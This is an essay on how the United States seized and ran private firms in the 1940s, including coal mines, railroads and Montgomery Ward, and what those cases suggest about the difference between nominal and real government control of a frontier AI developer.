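# What the US industrial seizures of the 1940s imply for a government takeover of AI developers

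## How the United States seized private firms in the 1940s, and what an AI developer consists of

During the Second World War, the United States government seized private factories, coal mines, railroads and a mail-order company, operated them for periods ranging from two days to more than three years, and then returned them. Most of these seizures arose from labor disputes; Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen of that kind. They make up most of the American experience with the government suddenly gaining the power to direct a private business, so they bear on what would happen if it took over a frontier AI developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The outcome depends largely on whether control is nominal or real. Control is nominal when the government has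 legal possession but the firm's own managers still make the operating decisions. It is real when officials can change what the firm does against its managers' wishes and can verify the change.

In a seizure, the government temporarily takes possession of property and operates it, or has somebody else operate it, while the owners keep title. Nationalization makes the state the lasting owner of a firm or a whole industry. Takeover is the broader term for any step by which the government gains the power to direct a firm, whether through seizure, ownership or legal compulsion. President Truman's 1952 order seizing the steel mills shows how little a seizure could disturb the owners. Unless the Secretary of Commerce directed otherwise, the steel companies' managements were to carry on their functions and collect and pay out money in the companies' own names, and the companies could still pay dividends.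 The U.S. Supreme Court reprinted the order when it struck down the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

In the same case, Justice Felix Frankfurter attached to his opinion a list of presidential seizures since the Civil War. It includes about fifty labor seizures between June 1941 and Japan's surrender in August 1945, nine more before the wartime powers expired at the end of 1946, and eight wartime seizures unrelated to labor disputes. The seizures varied widely in size, from a brass works in Minneapolis to half of the country's oil-refining capacity in October 1945. John L. Blackman's *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* (1967) counts 71 seizures in labor disputes. Ragan (1968) notes in a review, *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes by John L. Blackmun*, that Blackman's history goes back to Lincoln's seizure of the Philadelphia and Reading Railroad in 1864.

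Two statutes supplied most of the legal authority for the seizures. The Selective Training and Service Act of 1940, the draft law, let the president take a plant whose owner refused to fill a government order or to put it ahead of other work. That provision was better suited to uncooperative owners than to strikes, so in June 1943 Congress added the War Labor Disputes Act, or Smith-Connally Act. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* traces the act's origin to a coal miners' strike. Before seizing a plant over a labor dispute, the president had to investigate and then proclaim that a labor disturbance had interrupted the plant's operation, that the interruption would unduly impede or delay the war effort, and that seizure was necessary to ensure operation (U.S. Congress, 1943). The government had to return the plant to its owners as soon as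 practicable, and no later than sixty days after the plant had recovered its productive efficiency.

In 1941, before the second statute, Roosevelt issued three orders seizing plants in labor disputes. The orders cited no statute, only the firms' government contracts and the government's ownership of equipment or materials in the plants. However, *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman 1959), an official Army history, attributes the authority for them to the 1940 act.

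### The steps of a seizure

The procedure was based on an agreement that leaders of labor and management made after Pearl Harbor. They would give up strikes and lockouts for the duration of the war, and they asked the president for an agency whose decisions they would accept instead. Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board, with authority over wage rates and labor disputes. Its decisions were not legally binding. If a union or company rejected one, the board could only apply moral pressure and then send the case to the White House.

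The leather tanneries in and around Salem, Massachusetts, went through every stage in the second half of 1943. Fairchild and Grossman describe the dispute from the War Department's side. In August, a group of skilled workers broke away from the established Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO) union and formed an independent one. Strikes followed, and on 18 September the dispute went to the War Labor Board. Some weeks later the employer dismissed or laid off two members of the new union (the parties disputed which), and the union struck again. The board ordered the strikers back to work, but they refused. On 17 November the board referred the case to the president, who appealed personally to the union. The union ignored his appeal.

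At this point the president would sign an executive order naming a seizing agency, the department that would take possession. For Salem this was the War Department, which did not want the job and argued unsuccessfully that a civilian agency should take over a civilian business.

The government took possession quickly. At Air Associates, an aircraft parts maker in Bendix, New Jersey, the War Department recommended seizure on 30 October 1941, Roosevelt issued the order within a few hours, and an Army colonel took possession the next morning. The official in charge notified the managers that the government now held the property and usually told them what their role would be. In the 1952 steel case, the Secretary of Commerce did this through orders calling on the company presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States. The seizing agency could also have policing duties. One of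 Roosevelt's orders authorized the Secretary of War to protect the plants, everyone employed or seeking work there, and their families and homes.

The Salem managers cooperated. The Army took possession on 24 November, and 82 percent of the workforce came in when the tanneries reopened two days later. The Army declined to judge the disputed questions itself and asked the War Labor Board for instructions. The board barred the independent union from recruiting members or collecting dues on the premises until the case was decided. The Army held back partly as a matter of policy and partly because the 1943 act required a seizing agency to keep the existing terms of employment unless the board approved a change. In most of the Army's seizures, the company became the Army's agent for running the plant, and the two then had to work out case by case which responsibilities belonged to each.

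Early in December the breakaway union joined the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the CIO's larger rival. The War Department expected the AFL to have a steadying influence, so it left without waiting for the board. Frankfurter's list dates the return to 13 December, less than three weeks after the Army had arrived. In January the board ordered the two workers reinstated and provided for new union elections at the end of 1944. Both sides protested, but nobody went on strike.

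By the end of the war the Army had a routine for withdrawing from a seized company. Its labor officer was supposed to clear up pending grievances, hand over any union dues, press for a signed contract, and meet the local union leaders to explain the withdrawal and urge them to keep the peace. The handover was to come at the end of a shift if the government had been paying for operations, but could come mid-shift if the company had. Fairchild and Grossman admit that officers could sometimes manage far less than this checklist required.

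### What the government wanted

Ragan gives three purposes for presidential intervention in labor disputes: to stop violence, to keep production going and to mediate a settlement. Their relative importance shifted during the war. The first seizure followed a strike that began on 5 June 1941 at North American Aviation's plant in the Los Angeles area. According to a U.S. Senate committee print on emergency powers, Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of War to take the factory four days later because he considered fighter production urgent. Troops reopened it, and the government gave it back on 2 July. The motive was already mixed at Air Associates that autumn. The military needed the parts, but the company's management had also repeatedly defied the federal labor boards. In August 1942 the Army took over S. A. Woods, a Boston machine company whose shell plant was in full production, to enforce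 a War Labor Board order that the company had rejected.

By the time of the Salem seizure, the military need for the goods had disappeared, since the tanneries were processing leather for pocketbooks and other civilian products. On 2 December 1943 John Ohly, who worked on labor matters at the War Department, wrote in a memorandum for the files that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". He wrote that the department talked publicly about maintaining production, but cared about production at the tanneries only because uninterrupted work was part of a policy it had to uphold, which was that there would be no strikes during the war and that War Labor Board orders would be enforced.

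The memorandum is good evidence of motive, because Ohly wrote it for colleagues during the seizure and conceded that the public explanation was incomplete. It is weaker evidence about seizures in general, because it concerns plants of no military value. Fairchild and Grossman reach the same view, but they do not confirm it independently, since they took most of their account from Ohly's manuscript history of the seizures, which the Army later published as *Industrialists in olive drab* (1999). Frankfurter's list is a better check because it draws mainly on other material. It shows no work stoppage for at least eight of the wartime labor seizures, including Hughes Tool in Houston and the Humble Oil refinery at Ingleside, Texas. In those eight cases, the government put into effect something the War Labor Board had recommended, usually a wage increase or "maintenance of membership", a rule that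 workers who belong to the union must stay in it while the contract lasts.

A labor seizure was usually meant to get a plant running again or to impose a ruling, and often both. Neither aim required officials to know much about tanning leather or refining oil. The government wanted the plant to make what it had made the week before, with the same people, under terms that a board in Washington had already set. Fairchild and Grossman, who were writing the Army's official history of its own work, have this task in mind when they call seizure an unqualified success as a way of maintaining production, and an effective means of enforcement for as long as each seizure lasted. Their verdict applies to the seizure of an AI developer only to the extent that the task is similar.

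The eight wartime seizures unrelated to labor disputes had a more ambitious purpose. In most of them, the government thought the owners were running the business badly and set out to change how it was run.

- Brewster Aeronautical was late with Army and Navy aircraft in April 1942. Within about a month it had a new board of directors and new officers.
- Triumph Explosives had made $1.4 million in overpayments, presumably bribes, to procurement officers. It too got a new board, and its former officials faced indictment.
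- Remington Rand's plant at Southport, New York, was turning out unacceptable parts for the Norden bombsight, and the Navy sent in its own people to supervise.
- At Los Angeles Shipbuilding, where costs were excessive and work was behind schedule, another shipyard company took over operations for the rest of the war.

These cases come closer to real control than Salem does. But there are few of them, and in nearly all of them officials could judge the results against contract terms, such as the number of aircraft due by a given date or the specification that parts had to meet.

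### The parts of an AI developer

An officer who took over a tannery found most of the business on the premises, including the hides, machinery, accounts and workers. A guard at the gate could control what went in and out. A frontier AI developer is more dispersed, and a seizure would affect its parts in quite different ways.

An AI developer's best-known asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up an AI model. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights are a file. Anyone who has the file, suitable software and enough of the right chips can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original.

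Besides the weights, an AI developer has code and data. The code includes programs for preparing training material, spreading a training run over thousands of chips, testing a model and delivering it to users. The data include the training material and records of past experiments. Researchers can use the records of failed experiments to avoid repeating them.

The staff decide what to train and how. They choose experiments, notice when a training run is going wrong, and work out why. Some of what they know is in the code and the records, but some is tacit knowledge, which they have learned by experience and not written down.

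AI developers also depend on compute, the chips and data centers on which models are trained and run. They often rent it from cloud companies. Truman's 1952 order covered the plants, facilities and other property of the companies on an attached list. If a similar order named only an AI developer, the government would get the developer's rights under its rental contracts, but other companies would still own the buildings and chips and employ the technicians who maintain them. Officials could also name the cloud company. The Army did something similar in its second seizure of Montgomery Ward, the mail-order firm, when it added establishments that were outside the dispute but essential to operations, although these belonged to the same owner.

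Individuals, businesses and government departments mostly reach a model over the internet. An AI developer that serves its model from data centers can replace the model overnight, refuse certain requests or close an account. Whoever controls the service can therefore keep influencing how people use the model, whereas the tannery had no say over a hide once it had left the site.

Finally, investors pay for chips and training runs long before customers do. In a seizure they would keep their shares, but nothing would oblige them to invest more. The War Department faced a smaller version of this problem at Air Associates, whose finances were so weak that it was doubtful the company could afford the wages the union was asking for. Advance payments on its Army and Navy contracts and easier terms from its main bank kept it going. An AI developer needs so many chips that similar support could become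 a large and open-ended public expense.

### Four aims a takeover could have

A government might take over an AI developer to keep a service running. If hospitals or the armed forces relied on a model whose developer was about to go bankrupt or whose engineers were about to walk out, officials would want the same model to stay available on much the same terms. Most of the labor seizures had this aim of keeping operations going. Nominal control is easiest in this case, since managers who also want the business to continue need little supervision.

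A second possible aim is to change who may use a model and for what. Officials might order a developer to serve a military customer it had turned away, or to cut off some class of users. The War Labor Board's rulings are a partial parallel, because the government imposed a particular rule on a business that otherwise carried on as before. An older case on Frankfurter's list is closer in substance. In February 1862, Lincoln's government took over the telegraph lines, put them under military supervision and censored the messages. A censor could check a telegram by reading it, but to check whether a model follows a new rule across millions of different requests, officials would need people who understand the model and the software around it. At the start, most of those people would be the developer's own employees.

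Directing research would require still more of the government, which would have to decide which model to train next, which abilities to pursue or leave alone, and how much compute to use for safety testing. The closest wartime cases are Brewster and the other badly run suppliers, but they are only loosely comparable. The Navy knew what a good bombsight part was before it took over the plant. Nobody can write that kind of specification for a research result that does not yet exist, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether a researcher was stalling or had a hard problem.

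The government might instead want to stop and secure a developer's work, by halting a training run or withdrawing a model and preventing anyone from copying or removing the weights. In one respect this is less demanding than the other aims, because an official can have a data center switched off without knowing how to train a model. But it has no counterpart among the seizures of the Second World War. No entry on Frankfurter's list for those years gives stopping a firm's work as the reason for taking it, and under the 1943 act the president had to proclaim that the government needed to take the plant to keep it operating.

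## Coal mines and railroads: government possession under the same managers

The government's largest seizures covered most of an industry at once and relied almost entirely on the existing managers. On 1 May 1943, during a national dispute between the mine owners and the miners' union, Roosevelt ordered Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, to take possession of the coal mines where miners had struck or threatened to. Ickes telegraphed 4,300 soft-coal and 450 hard-coal mine operators, ordering them to continue production as "operating managers for the United States", according to the National Archives' *You Can’t Dig Coal With Bayonets* (2018). The Interior Department seized coal mines again in November 1943, April 1945 and May 1946, each time because of strikes. The 1946 seizure lasted until the end of June 1947.

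### What possession meant at one mine

The Pewee Coal Company ran a small soft-coal mine in Campbell County, Tennessee, which the government held during all four rounds. The company's claims for compensation made an unusual amount of paperwork public. In *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1958), the U.S. Court of Claims reproduced the orders, regulations and letters for the last three rounds.

Under the order of November 1943, the president of each listed company became operating manager for the United States unless he objected within ten days. Pewee's president, Frank Garland, who owned 30 percent of the stock, did not object. He remained a company employee and did not count as a federal officer under the personnel laws. The regulations required him to follow the mine's established practices and stay within the limits the company had set on his authority. If the company refused to consent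 to an action, he had to report the refusal and could proceed only on a direct order from the Coal Mines Administrator. Profits and losses stayed with the company unless the Administrator ordered otherwise in writing.

The regulations were much stricter for uncooperative companies. A regional manager could issue operating instructions and keep people off the premises, and the Administrator could dismiss the operating manager and appoint an outsider. These rules would have let officials take real control of any mine they held.

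They did little of this at Pewee. Garland raised the American flag and put up a notice of government possession, and the miners came back to work. During the second period, federal directives increased the miners' vacation pay by $1,080 in total, limited the company's freedom to shift men to Sunday work, and told mine managers to buy the tools of miners paid by the ton. The court found that Garland was otherwise free to run the company as he saw fit. *Pewee Coal Co. v. United States* (1950), an earlier ruling by the same court, notes that at the first seizure the government told the company's president to go on selling coal as before. The company also kept making its own engineering decisions. In a letter of November 1943, Garland mentioned as background that it had just opened a new seam.

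His correspondence with the Interior Department suggests how closely officials followed the mine. On 20 November he proposed to run it exactly as he would for the stockholders, to fine the miners a dollar a day for their latest strike, and to refuse them a $40 settlement for past underground travel time. Almost four weeks later, the Deputy Administrator forbade the fines for that strike and passed on Ickes's view that owners and miners should settle the travel claim themselves. Meanwhile Garland had written again to say that he needed about $5,000 by 1 December for wages and supplies, and that he thought a prudent owner would close the mine until the government raised the ceiling price of coal. He added that the miners were refusing to work the nine-hour shifts introduced under the contract that Ickes had just negotiated with their union. The department sent no money and took no other action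 on the letter.

Pewee was a small mine that lost money every year until at least 1949, and officials may have watched larger mines more closely. In its findings of fact, the court attributed the losses mainly to inadequate equipment and poor management, although in its opinion it used the milder phrase "other causes" instead of poor management. Either way, the Interior Department left Garland in charge throughout the three periods covered by the ruling.

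### Strikes under possession and the contract of 1946

Government possession ended the strikes at Pewee, but it did not prevent general coal strikes in 1943. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strikes in 1943* (1944) counts four general coal stoppages that year, one in May, two in June and one in November. The government held the mines throughout both June strikes. *Coal Strike*, a newspaper report from early June, put the number of strikers at 500,000. Ickes announced that the government, as operator of the mines, would fine 530,000 miners a dollar for each of the five days they had been out, as the Wairarapa Times-Age reported in *New Agreement* (1943). Coal stoppages accounted for more than 69 percent of the working time American industry lost to strikes in 1943.

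Government possession still mattered to the union. On 23 June its president, John L. Lewis, ordered the miners back until 31 October, provided that the government stayed in control. He said they would be working for the government, not the operators, according to the Dominion's *Coal Strike Off* (1943). Pewee's owners got their mine back on 12 October, and another general strike followed in early November. This time Roosevelt, in his *Statement on Seizure of the Coal Mines* (1943), authorized Ickes to negotiate a contract with the miners for as long as the government held the mines. The union could therefore bargain with the Interior Department, although the same executives ran the mines and the same companies paid the wages. In May 1944 the War Labor Board approved a wage agreement between Lewis and most of the soft-coal operators. According to *Coal Wage Agreement*, a press report of the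 decision, government control was expected to end as a result. Pewee's mine went back to its owners a month later.

The contract of 1946 went much further. After another soft-coal strike, Truman ordered the mines seized in May, and on 29 May Lewis signed an agreement with Julius Krug, who had succeeded Ickes. A photograph in the Truman Library (1946) shows the president looking on. Wieck (1947), in *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest*, collected the documents of the dispute for the Russell Sage Foundation, with an introduction that is sympathetic to the miners but also reports the operators' objections. The Krug-Lewis agreement had several parts:

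- The director of the federal Bureau of Mines would issue a mine safety code. If a mine was slow to correct violations, the Coal Mines Administrator could act against its operating manager.
- A safety committee of miners, paid by the union while on committee duty, could require the manager to remove workers from any area that it believed to be in immediate danger.
- The operators would pay five cents per ton of coal into a new welfare and retirement fund. The government and the union would each appoint one trustee, and these two would choose a third.
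- Trustees appointed by the union would take over the medical funds, which came out of the miners' wages and which the operators had until then administered.

The agreement also provided for a government survey of housing, sanitation and medical care in the coalfields. The operators objected to the compulsory safety code, the powers of the safety committees, mandatory overtime pay and the administration of the welfare fund, much of which they had refused in negotiations that spring. The government was therefore imposing terms that the managers opposed. Before the agreement, the Bureau of Mines could not enforce its inspectors' recommendations, and its staff had been allowed into mines without the owner's consent only since 1941. At Pewee, Garland followed the agreement, which added about $3,065 to the company's costs over thirteen months. The terms also spread beyond the seized mines when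 the hard-coal operators accepted a closely similar contract in June, as the Press reported in *Mine Dispute Ended* (1946).

The government's control was narrow but real. Officials imposed requirements that managers opposed, and the safety rules let officials get information from federal inspectors and the miners underground as well as from managers. The agreement did not cover where to dig, what machinery to buy or whom to sell to.

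### The railroads under the Army

The Army's control of the railroads was even more limited. It took the Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific in July 1950, two weeks into a switchmen's strike, and 196 other railroads in late August, before a planned national strike could begin. It held them until 1952. *Brief for Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers* (O'Brien, Weyand and colleagues, 1952), which the railway unions submitted to the Supreme Court in that year's steel case, says the Army signed an operating agreement with each railroad within days of taking it. The agreements returned operation to the companies and gave the government only the rights it needed to prevent a labor dispute from interrupting service.

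The government flew no flags over the railroads, stationed no representatives at them and made no inventory of the property. The railroads went on hiring, dismissing and assigning staff. They signed more than a hundred union contracts without the United States as a party. In February 1951 the Army directed the railroads to raise wages by 5 cents an hour for road crews and 12½ cents for yard crews. When some railroads declined, the Army suggested that they bargain further with the unions. The unions calculated from official reports that the railroads had made $1.66 billion in net operating profits after taxes since the seizure.

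The unions had their own case against the railroad seizure pending, so it suited them to portray the Army's role as slight and the railroads' gains as large. However, they quoted the operating agreements and the president's orders directly, and cited trial testimony for much of the rest, so the government could easily have exposed a false description. Their argument that the companies had stopped bargaining seriously because possession protected them from strikes is harder to check. Their best evidence is from March 1952, when a vice president of the New York Central offered to fly to Cleveland for talks during a strike on part of his line, then cancelled once a court had ordered the strikers back. This is only one incident, told by one side, but it suggests that a seizure can benefit the managers it leaves in charge by strengthening their position against their own workforce.

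### Why the courts called it a taking

Pewee's claim for the first period of possession, from May to October 1943, reached the Supreme Court in 1951. The company had lost $36,128.96 in those months and wanted the government to pay all of it. The government disputed that it had taken the company's property. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for property the government takes for public use, so the government would owe nothing if its possession had been too slight to count as a taking.

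In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that there had been a taking. Justice Hugo Black relied on the government's own actions. It had made mine officials agree to act as its agents, posted signs reading "United States Property!" and appealed to miners to dig coal as a public duty. Black refused to treat these actions as a sham. He pointed out that in the miners' union's 1947 contempt case, the Court had already rejected the union's argument that the government's role in the mines was mostly fictional.

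The justices split five to four over payment. The majority upheld the lower court's award of $2,241.26, which mainly covered extra wages that the company had paid to comply with a War Labor Board decision. Black and three others thought that a government operating a business should normally bear its losses, as any proprietor would. But the company had not appealed for more, so they did not have to decide whether it should recover the rest of its losses. Justice Stanley Reed, whose separate opinion FindLaw reprints, agreed with the award on narrower grounds. He wrote that when the government merely supervises a business for a short time, rather than ousting the owners and putting their property to new uses, it should pay only for losses that its own acts caused. The four dissenters would have awarded nothing, because the company had not shown that the government had cost it any money.

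In 1958 the Court of Claims decided the later Pewee cases and awarded the company another $4,145.48 plus interest, again for the benefits the government had ordered. Over the four periods the company lost about $108,000 and recovered about $6,400.

The Court was deciding who should pay, so it did not matter that the company's president had kept making the decisions. A government could therefore take legal possession of an AI developer and become liable for the cost of the government's orders without gaining effective control of the research. On Black's view, it might also have to bear the operating losses. Reed called this prospect disastrous for businesses with a long record of losses, which could include an AI developer that depends on investors' money.

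### A test of real control

Real control depended on whether officials could set prices, hire and dismiss people, redirect output, and check what managers told them. In the coal and railroad seizures, officials had little ability to do most of these things, though for different reasons in each industry.

The government controlled coal prices through wartime ceilings that applied with or without a seizure. Garland's request for a higher ceiling went unanswered even while he was nominally the government's manager. The Interior Department had given itself the power to replace an operating manager, whereas the Army left hiring and firing on the railroads to the companies. Neither agency tried to redirect output in the cases described here, since the Interior Department wanted as much coal as possible and the Army wanted the trains to run.

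Oversight was the weakest part of the arrangement. The department asked Garland in early November 1943 to return a form, and he sent it only after a reminder in December. The regulations also required each company, when possession ended, either to ratify what its manager had done or to submit detailed accounts. Pewee never complied, and after the third period it ignored a written reminder. Officials learned from Garland that the miners were not working the agreed hours, and might not have noticed if he hadn't told them.

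In some ways coal was also easy to supervise. The Interior Department already had a Bituminous Coal Division, whose field managers became the regional managers of the seized mines, and it could draw on the Bureau of Mines for mining engineers and inspectors. Tonnage was easy to count, and miners could tell whether they had received their vacation pay. If officials at Pewee knew little about the mine, it was mostly because the government had seized thousands of others and did not want to run any of them.

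### An AI developer under its own executives

Suppose the government took possession of a frontier AI developer, named its chief executive operating manager for the United States, and told everybody to carry on. This might well be enough to keep a service available, since users would notice an outage within minutes.

Nominal control could also change some contract terms. Officials could order the developer to serve a government department, which would soon know whether it had access to the model. They could also set prices and check the invoices. These orders resemble the wage and benefit directives in the coal mines, because the intended beneficiaries can tell whether the managers have complied.

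Training is much harder to supervise. Suppose officials ordered the developer to use a fifth of its compute for safety research. Data center records would show how many chips each job used and for how long, but not whether a job labeled as safety research really was. To find that out, someone would have to read the code, understand what the experiment was meant to test, and know what else the researchers could have done with the same chips. Similarly, if an executive says that a change the government wants would ruin the next model, an official who cannot judge the claim has to take the executive's word for it.

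Dismissing the executive would not solve this problem, because the official would then depend on the successor, or on the research staff, for the same judgment. The power to hire and dismiss is useful only if officials can recognize good work.

The Krug-Lewis agreement suggests a partial remedy. It combined a written code with federal specialists, and it gave a committee of miners the authority to stop work in a particular place. An AI developer's staff could have a similar committee, with the right to halt a training run and report directly to officials. But the miners were judging dangers to their own lives, and a union independent of the mine owners paid them for committee work. AI researchers may own shares in the company they are supposed to check, and they often disagree about which experiments are dangerous. A committee could still report such disagreements to the government, but officials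 would need to understand the arguments.

Staff at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), who test AI models, would be an obvious choice to supervise a seized developer. But testing shows how a model behaves under test conditions. To supervise its training, officials would also have to judge unfinished work and follow decisions as researchers make them. The embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would be closer to that work because they would be inside the companies. However, their job would be to evaluate the developer, which is different from directing it. They would also be there under an arrangement with the developer, and the government would have to persuade them to serve under a seizure.

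The Interior Department had to deal with more than 4,700 operators at once, but officials taking over a single AI developer could assign all their specialists to it. With enough specialists and full access to the code and experiment records, officials could learn far more about the developer than Ickes's department knew about Pewee. Much would depend on whether those specialists already worked for the government on the day of the seizure. Otherwise, the retained managers would be making the decisions while the government hired and briefed specialists.

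A good argument for keeping the managers anyway is that it preserved output. The Court of Claims saw no evidence that the Pewee mine could have operated at all during the strikes without the seizure. With Garland in charge, the mine produced about 42,000 tons between November 1943 and June 1944. An official from Washington probably would not have done better at short notice, and an outsider would find an AI developer even harder to run. If the government removed the developer's executives, it could disrupt the service it wanted to protect.

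But the Pewee figures also show that a seizure can succeed in this sense with little change at the mine. During those months, the mine produced coal at a rate of roughly 66,000 tons a year, well short of the 100,000 tons on which its lease guaranteed the landowners a royalty. It kept losing money, with the same equipment and the same man in charge. That was acceptable to a government that wanted coal and an end to the strike. If the government wanted an AI developer to change the direction of its research, it could learn very little about compliance from continued output, because a developer that had ignored the order could be just as productive.

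## S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward: what happened when managers refused to cooperate

Unlike Garland at Pewee and the railroad executives, the managers of Air Associates, S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward were unwilling to work for the government. Officials had to find a way to run each business without them, or at least to keep them from obstructing it, and officials tried a different method at each company.

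### Air Associates: new managers under the same owners

Air Associates started as a small dealer in standard airplane parts and moved into manufacturing as the government's aircraft program grew. By the autumn of 1941 it had about $1.4 million in Army contracts and substantial Navy ones. That June, its workers had narrowly voted for the United Automobile Workers as their union. The management kept challenging the result and refused to cooperate with the National Defense Mediation Board, the forerunner of the War Labor Board. The Army Air Forces warned the company that it could lose its contracts, but this had no effect. They then found they could not move the orders elsewhere at short notice.

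Time magazine reported that 2,100 soldiers took the factory, armed with machine guns and fixed bayonets. The Army took direct charge of production. It would not negotiate the labor contract, partly because the company would have to live with the terms after the Army left. Instead it urged the company's directors to replace the management, which they reluctantly did. The new president was willing to meet the union but no more willing than his predecessor, F. Leroy Hill, to accept its demands. The two sides signed a contract on 26 December, and the Army left three days later.

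Within three months the company had again fallen behind on production. According to the Army's official history of wartime manpower, it improved only when the old managers regained control in April 1942. This is weak evidence that Hill's team was better at making aircraft parts, because a company so short of money might have fallen behind under any managers. But the War Department had mainly wanted a president who would talk to the union, and willingness to do that is a poor test of whether someone can run a factory.

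### S. A. Woods: another company runs the plant

The directors of S. A. Woods could not install new management because the president, Harry Dodge, and the vice president held a controlling interest. The company had made woodworking machinery in Boston for about ninety years. It also made electric motors and, since 1940, shells. Dodge objected to a War Labor Board order requiring maintenance of union membership and arbitration of disputes under the contract. He invited the board to sue him so that a court could rule on its powers, but the board declined.

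*Executive Order 9225* (Roosevelt, 1942) authorized the Secretary of War to operate the S. A. Woods plant through any person or "instrumentality" he chose, and to exercise the company's contractual rights. This gave the Army much more freedom than another of Roosevelt's orders, which required it to let the existing managers continue managing as far as the order's aims allowed.

Most of what is known about the next few weeks comes from Ohly's history. The HUB History podcast episode *When the US Army Invaded South Boston* quotes it at length and adds reports from the Boston Globe. On the evening of 19 August 1942, Major Ralph Gow, who had been a production manager at a manufacturing company before the war, arrived with 200 military police. Dodge promised to cooperate fully if the Army took only the shell plant, but to oppose it by every available means if it took the others too. Gow did not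 yet know how the plants depended on one another. He telephoned Washington, then took the shell plant and the corporate records. The War Department took the rest the next morning. Two days after Gow arrived, the Army dismissed Dodge and the vice president.

Gow then had to take over work the managers had done and deal with problems they were now causing. The company had decided to end its employees' group insurance. The status of its sales offices around the country was unclear, and the company would be in financial trouble if the government did not pay for the inventory it had seized. After meeting with company representatives, Gow's officers believed that Woods was preparing to sue for damages. Gow negotiated with insurers to keep the workers covered and had the company's invoices reissued in his name. The Army assured suppliers that it would pay them and customers that their orders were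 on the way, and the workers began to receive government paychecks.

These paychecks raised a legal problem. The War Department doubted that it could require people on a federal payroll to remain in a union, or spend federal money on a back-dated wage increase that the company had promised. A private employer could do both, so in late September the department decided to bring one in. It chose the Murray Company of Texas, a small manufacturer of cotton-processing machinery, after confirming with the union that Murray had a good labor record.

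The government used condemnation, its power to take property for public use, to obtain a lease on the Woods plants, and passed the lease on to Murray. Murray would rent the buildings and machines at a percentage of their appraised value and buy most of the inventory at cost. It would pay for woodworking machines and repair parts only if it used them. In return it received shell contracts similar to those Woods had held, and signed a union contract that included everything Dodge had refused. The troops left in mid-October.

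The arrangement solved the labor dispute, but the government came to depend on Murray. Later in the war the Army could get all the shells it needed elsewhere at lower cost, and its Ordnance Department repeatedly proposed ending the contracts. By then woodworking machinery was scarce nationwide, and much of the lumber industry relied on Woods machines, whose spare parts often came only from South Boston. Without the shell contracts, Murray had no obligation to make these less profitable products. The War Department therefore told the Ordnance Department to keep buying the shells.

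Murray ran the plant until the summer of 1945, and the government gave it back at the end of August. Dodge sued, and his company eventually won $889,743.73. He remained its president until he died in 1957. The labor specialists at Army headquarters thought the case proved that a private company could operate seized property, but the Army never used the method again.

### Montgomery Ward under the Commerce Department

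Montgomery Ward was a far larger business than Woods. *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (Sullivan 1945), the federal judge's opinion on the second seizure, put its sales at about $600 million a year to some 30 million customers, through 640 department stores, 190 catalogue offices and nine mail-order houses. The company ran these operations from its offices in Chicago. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and the New Deal, and early in 1944 he stopped dealing with the union at the Chicago properties, saying it no longer represented most of the workers. The union struck on 12 April, and on 25 April Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over.

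Under Secretary of Commerce Wayne Taylor asked Avery to call his staff together and tell them to cooperate. Avery said he would do the opposite. Attorney General Francis Biddle, who was in the room, writes in American Heritage that he told Taylor, "Take him out!" Two soldiers made a seat of their hands and lifted Avery onto it while their officer kept apologizing to him. Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of the soldiers carrying him from the building.

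Waxman and Weitzman write that the seizure had limited effect because Avery, even after losing his office, could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. They give no example of an order he gave this way, but other descriptions of the seizure make the claim plausible. In one report, apparently from these days, Time described executives below the top sitting in their offices, supervising work and initialing memos as usual. Government posters forbade anyone to dismiss an employee without official permission, and an executive who tore one down went to jail. The American Heritage Center (2018), which holds company records, writes that the Commerce Department "nominally ran" the business.

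The seizure was also unpopular in an election year. In a Gallup poll published on 6 May 1944, about 60 percent of Americans called it a mistake. Three days later Jesse Jones, the Secretary of Commerce, returned the company. By then the employees had gone back to work and voted to keep their union, so the immediate dispute seemed settled and the government could withdraw. Avery then refused to extend the old contract. Later that month the government seized another Ward property, a factory in Springfield, Illinois, that made parts for military aircraft, and the War Department ran it.

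### Montgomery Ward under the Army

By December the company was again defying the War Labor Board, this time over ten retail stores. Workers at four of them, in the Detroit area, were on strike. In a statement reprinted by The American Presidency Project, Roosevelt warned that workers in critical war plants might join them. The War Department argued that soldiers should not be running a mail-order company, but it got the job because the Commerce Department had done so badly in the spring.

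The Army took over on 28 December with different tactics. Time's *The Army's Here Again* describes how Major General Joseph Byron left Avery at his desk and moved into the office next door. Byron and his staff used a pay telephone down the hall for a day, until Army technicians installed their own switchboard. Company officials refused to hand over the books, so Byron's officers searched for and found them. Time reported that Avery had no work to do and spent his days talking to the company's lawyers, though he told reporters that he was still running the company.

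According to The Bend Bulletin's *U.S. Takes Over More Properties Of Ward Firm* (1945), Byron sent Army officers, some with long experience in retailing, to each property. He told them to take charge of receipts and spending, examine the payrolls and replace anyone who refused instructions. He also began steps that could have exposed the people they replaced to the draft. Within a week he had taken two more warehouses in Detroit because his officers reported that they could not operate effectively there without them. The Army dismissed store managers and senior supervisors. It kept other supervisors but had to check constantly that they followed its rules.

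The Army came closer to real control here than the Interior Department had at Pewee. The company had banned union activity and union bulletin boards on its premises. The Army obtained a ruling on the ban from the National Labor Relations Board and promptly put the ruling into effect. The company had also refused to tell the unions what individual employees earned. The Army consulted three government bodies and then gave the unions the figures. It could do this because it had the records and no longer needed the company's managers to produce them.

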